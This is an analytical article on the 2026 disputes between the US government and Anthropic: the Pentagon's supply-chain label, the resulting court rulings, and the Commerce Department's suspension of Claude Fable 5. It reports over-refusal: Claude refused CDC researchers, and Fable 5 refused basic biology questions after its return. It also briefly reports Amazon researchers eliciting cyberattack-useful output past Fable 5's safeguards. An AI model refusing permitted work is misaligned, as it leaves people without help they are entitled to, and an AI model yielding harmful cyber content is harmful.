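- invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

The two threats contradict each other, since a company can hardly be both a danger to the military's systems and indispensable to them. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in San Francisco, later treated the contradiction as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

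Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and said no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

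Hegseth's ban on Pentagon contractors doing business with Anthropic could have done more damage than losing every federal contract. Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power, and both sell services to the Pentagon. If they had been forced to choose between the two customers, Anthropic might have lost its data centres. Hegseth had no legal authority for the ban, and Lin struck it down as a secondary boycott.

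On 3 March he made the formal designation under two separate laws. Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo, writing that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war and that it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and said "we are very close here".

Hegseth made two threats. He carried out the one that pushed Anthropic away, but he did not use the Defense Production Act, which would have given the Pentagon some control over the company.

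### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because challenges under the two laws go to different places.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
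| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force, with a request for a rehearing pending |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. It also conceded that the model was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

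The appeals judges reached the opposite result on much the same events. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that in April they refused to suspend the label, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military purchasing in wartime. The war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. In September the majority held that the 2018 law does not require hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's alleged statement that a possible operation would break its terms.

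Both points are weaker than they sound. The first involves researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The second concerns a remark by an unnamed executive, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to the use in question. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law did require malice.

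The majority also accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company can't access or change the model afterwards, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. This part of the ruling matters most for a takeover. The Pentagon can't tell a lab how to train a model, but it can now treat trained refusals as grounds for excluding the lab, which gives other labs that want military contracts a reason to train their models differently.

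Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the question of how far the principle would extend. A logistics contractor might count as a supply chain risk for refusing to send staff into a war zone without protection, as might a cloud provider for threatening to cut off a government customer that hadn't paid its bills.

### Where the dispute stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects this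 one to succeed because the same court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials had nearly finished moving classified systems off Anthropic's models and had begun deploying other frontier models tuned for military use. The switch took longer than the announcements implied. The Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

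On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in the court record, and he may have been describing older terms. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said the department did not use it for "war activities" or for anything Anthropic refused to allow, which leaves room for other uses.

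### The release and withdrawal of Fable 5

The second episode began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell freely. In April, Anthropic gave it to selected companies that maintain critical infrastructure so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. On 9 June, the company released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had extra safeguards that blocked some requests about cyber security and biology.

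Amazon researchers could still get Fable 5 to provide information useful for a cyberattack, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said other capable models, including its own older Claude Opus 4.8, could have found the same vulnerability. It also said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

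On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees and people living in the United States. Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in which the United States used export controls to restrict a specific frontier model for national-security reasons.

The directive left Americans free to use the models, yet Anthropic switched both off for all customers the same day. The reason lies in how export law treats people and how companies use AI:

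1. Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export".
2. A company that sells a model online usually doesn't know its users' nationality. An email address and a credit card don't show it.
3. Many requests don't come directly from a person. Businesses build Claude into their own software, so a request may come from a sales platform or coding tool that hundreds of people share.
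4. Anthropic would therefore have had to check not only its own customers but also their employees and contractors, and any automated program that passed on their requests.
5. Wilful violations of export law can lead to prison, so guessing was not a sensible option.

A lab that had already verified every user's nationality could have kept serving Americans. The government's legal power was therefore narrower than the effect it had in June, and officials may not have expected a worldwide shutdown. But any lab that sells a model in the usual way, without these checks, would face the same choice.

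### The terms of its return

Anthropic had sued the Pentagon within days, but it negotiated with Commerce. On 26 June the government let it provide Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the talks had made "significant progress" and that the company had committed to work with the government on standards for assessing the security of AI models. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services regained access soon afterwards.

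The model came back with tighter safeguards that blocked more cyber-security requests and passed some of them to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Within days users complained that it refused basic biology questions and had become worse at ordinary programming. Anthropic admitted that some routine coding tasks would go to Opus 4.8, and promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work.

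So the government both delayed a commercial model and influenced how it behaved for every customer, including Americans whom the directive had never covered. That influence was limited, because Anthropic designed the fix for the risk the government had named.

Officials have never published a full account of the decision. Commerce issued the directive, but in The Cairo Review's assessment several agencies took part, probably including the NSA. The Review describes cloud companies, labs, intelligence agencies and the White House improvising the process. It also suggests that cloud providers such as Amazon may become "quasi-regulators", since they host the models and can take their concerns straight to the White House. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also develops competing models, so its reports will not always be disinterested.

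### The NSA and Mythos

While the Pentagon was defending its blacklist in court, one of its own agencies, the NSA, was reportedly using Anthropic's best model, Mythos. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited April news reports that both the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump said the government would never do business with Anthropic again, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on the model. Lin pointed out that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would seek such help from a company it considered an intolerable risk.

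Press reports in early June went further, saying the NSA was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. The Cairo Review presumes this was preparation for offensive operations. The reports are second-hand, but they fit what Michael said in May, when he called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the government was handling as a whole, because the model was so good at finding and patching software flaws.

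It is unclear whether the June directive interrupted the NSA's work. Anthropic can't shut down a copy of Claude that the Pentagon has installed on its own systems, so if the NSA ran Mythos the same way, its copy would have kept working. The agency would then have had exclusive access to the model, though by accident, for the nearly three weeks that American companies went without it.

The NSA appears to have been an Anthropic customer with unusually early access, and Anthropic offered national-security customers free help securing critical software. Nothing in these reports suggests that the NSA decided what Anthropic trained.

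### Which degree of control each episode reached

A government's role in a frontier lab can range from customer to tester, holder of release authority, director of the work and owner. The Pentagon began as Anthropic's customer and then stopped being one. It tried to buy Claude on its own terms, failed, and punished the company. The punishment doesn't fit on this scale, because a government that can cut a lab off from its suppliers can destroy the lab but can't use that power to direct its work.

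Carrying out the Defense Production Act threat would have given the Pentagon more control over Anthropic. An order to supply Claude without the two contractual limits would have made the state a customer that the company could not refuse. If officials had also made Anthropic train a version that no longer refused military tasks, they would have been directing the company's work. An order from Hegseth to train such a version would have met much of the definition of a takeover.

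The order against Fable 5 reached the third degree. For 19 days the government decided who could have the model, and the company could only negotiate. A civilian department held this authority, at least formally, so the order was not a takeover by the security agencies. The NSA's use of Mythos is an example of the first degree.

### What sceptics can take from the episodes

Sceptics can point out that Anthropic kept its shareholders, managers, staff and model weights through both episodes. It also kept its two limits, and no official told it what to train next. In November it made a record stock-market debut while the Pentagon's label was still in force. If a government this angry, whose president called the company's leaders "Leftwing nut jobs", chose not to seize it, seizure seems unlikely in calmer conditions.

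They can also point to the June order. It came from the Commerce Department, which handles trade, lasted less than three weeks, and had modest conditions. Commerce could have kept the controls on indefinitely or demanded the model's weights, but it did neither.

### What the rival forecasters can take from them

Forecasters of soft nationalisation can reply that they never predicted government ownership. The government used one directive to stop a leading commercial product worldwide within hours, without an AI statute, a published standard or a court hearing. It relied on export law, which Congress had not written for chatbots. The executive order signed earlier that month had set up only voluntary tests.

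They can add that the effects outlasted the order. Fable 5 kept its tighter safeguards, and OpenAI could not release GPT-5.6 more widely until July. The Cairo Review predicts that each improvised intervention will strengthen the case for permanent powers, because the Fable 5 dispute showed that there is no settled way to resolve such disagreements.

This second reading seems clearly right on the narrow question of who could stop a release in June 2026, but its supporters have more trouble explaining February. The Cairo Review expects a state that depends on frontier models to demand assured access and the right to override the lab. The Pentagon demanded both, but when Anthropic refused, it removed the model over about seven months and turned to other suppliers rather than tightening its control.

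The sceptics' reading is also incomplete because the courts were still deciding how much power the Pentagon has. Lin's ruling protects a lab that argues with the government in public, while the appeals ruling lets officials exclude a lab because its terms or training might get in the way. If the appeals ruling survives, labs that sell to the Pentagon will have much less room to refuse, and the government will have less need of the Defense Production Act because it can get its terms by threatening exclusion.

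### How the six arguments did

The **private money** argument implied that Anthropic would survive. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.3% of the company's revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026, so Anthropic could afford to refuse. By the company's own estimate, the label cost it more than the contract was worth, with billions of dollars in lost business, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Anthropic's revenue did not delay the June order. The company was earning about $90 million a day from all its products, and it switched off its best one the day the order came.

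The **thin expertise** argument predicted the government's behavior better than the other arguments did. The Pentagon built its case on a technical claim about access to deployed models, then had to withdraw it. Commerce acted on a finding by Amazon's researchers, and Anthropic designed the remedy. No agency tried to run or modify a model itself. But a shortage of experts did not stop officials from acting, and it may have made their actions cruder. A better-staffed office might have asked Anthropic to fix the weakness without first cutting off every foreign user.

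**The global supply chain** played no visible part, since nobody tried to take chips or data centres. The industry's international character instead weakened the sceptics' case. Anthropic had foreign customers and employees everywhere, so a rule about foreigners shut down the whole product.

The availability of open-weight models did not deter officials from imposing controls, as sceptics had argued it would. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it said that other models could find the same vulnerability, but the controls stayed until it had added safeguards. Sceptics can still say that the order achieved little because customers could download a strong Chinese model the next day. That may well be true, but it doesn't change the fact that their argument failed to predict what officials would do.

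**Industry influence** has a mixed record. Four technology trade associations filed a brief for Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in a personal capacity. Retired military officers and 149 former judges also supported it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The appeals court still ruled against Anthropic. OpenAI had already signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, and Amazon had helped bring about the June order. Anthropic's access to Lutnick probably helped end that order quickly, though a lab with less access might have got the same result by making the same changes.

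The argument from **deregulatory politics** was the least accurate in predicting restraint. Trump personally ordered agencies to drop a private company's product and threatened the company with criminal consequences, and his Commerce Department then restricted a model three days after its release. The argument better predicted what followed, since Commerce lifted the controls and the administration did not ask Congress for a licensing law.

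All six fit the fact that the state did not seize Anthropic, but it is hard to believe they caused it. The record of the February meeting suggests a simpler reason, which is Tabarrok's argument that the state will buy what it needs. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and OpenAI agreed to supply it within hours of the break. This argument doesn't depend on the government being poor, unskilled or friendly to business, though it does assume that the labs are roughly interchangeable.

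In April the government wanted Mythos, which it apparently could not replace as easily with another company's model, and it resumed talks with Anthropic, which it had just banned. An agency that can't do without one lab's model has a reason to make peace with that lab, but also a reason to compel it. Officials made peace in this case, but Anthropic was willing to help at the time.
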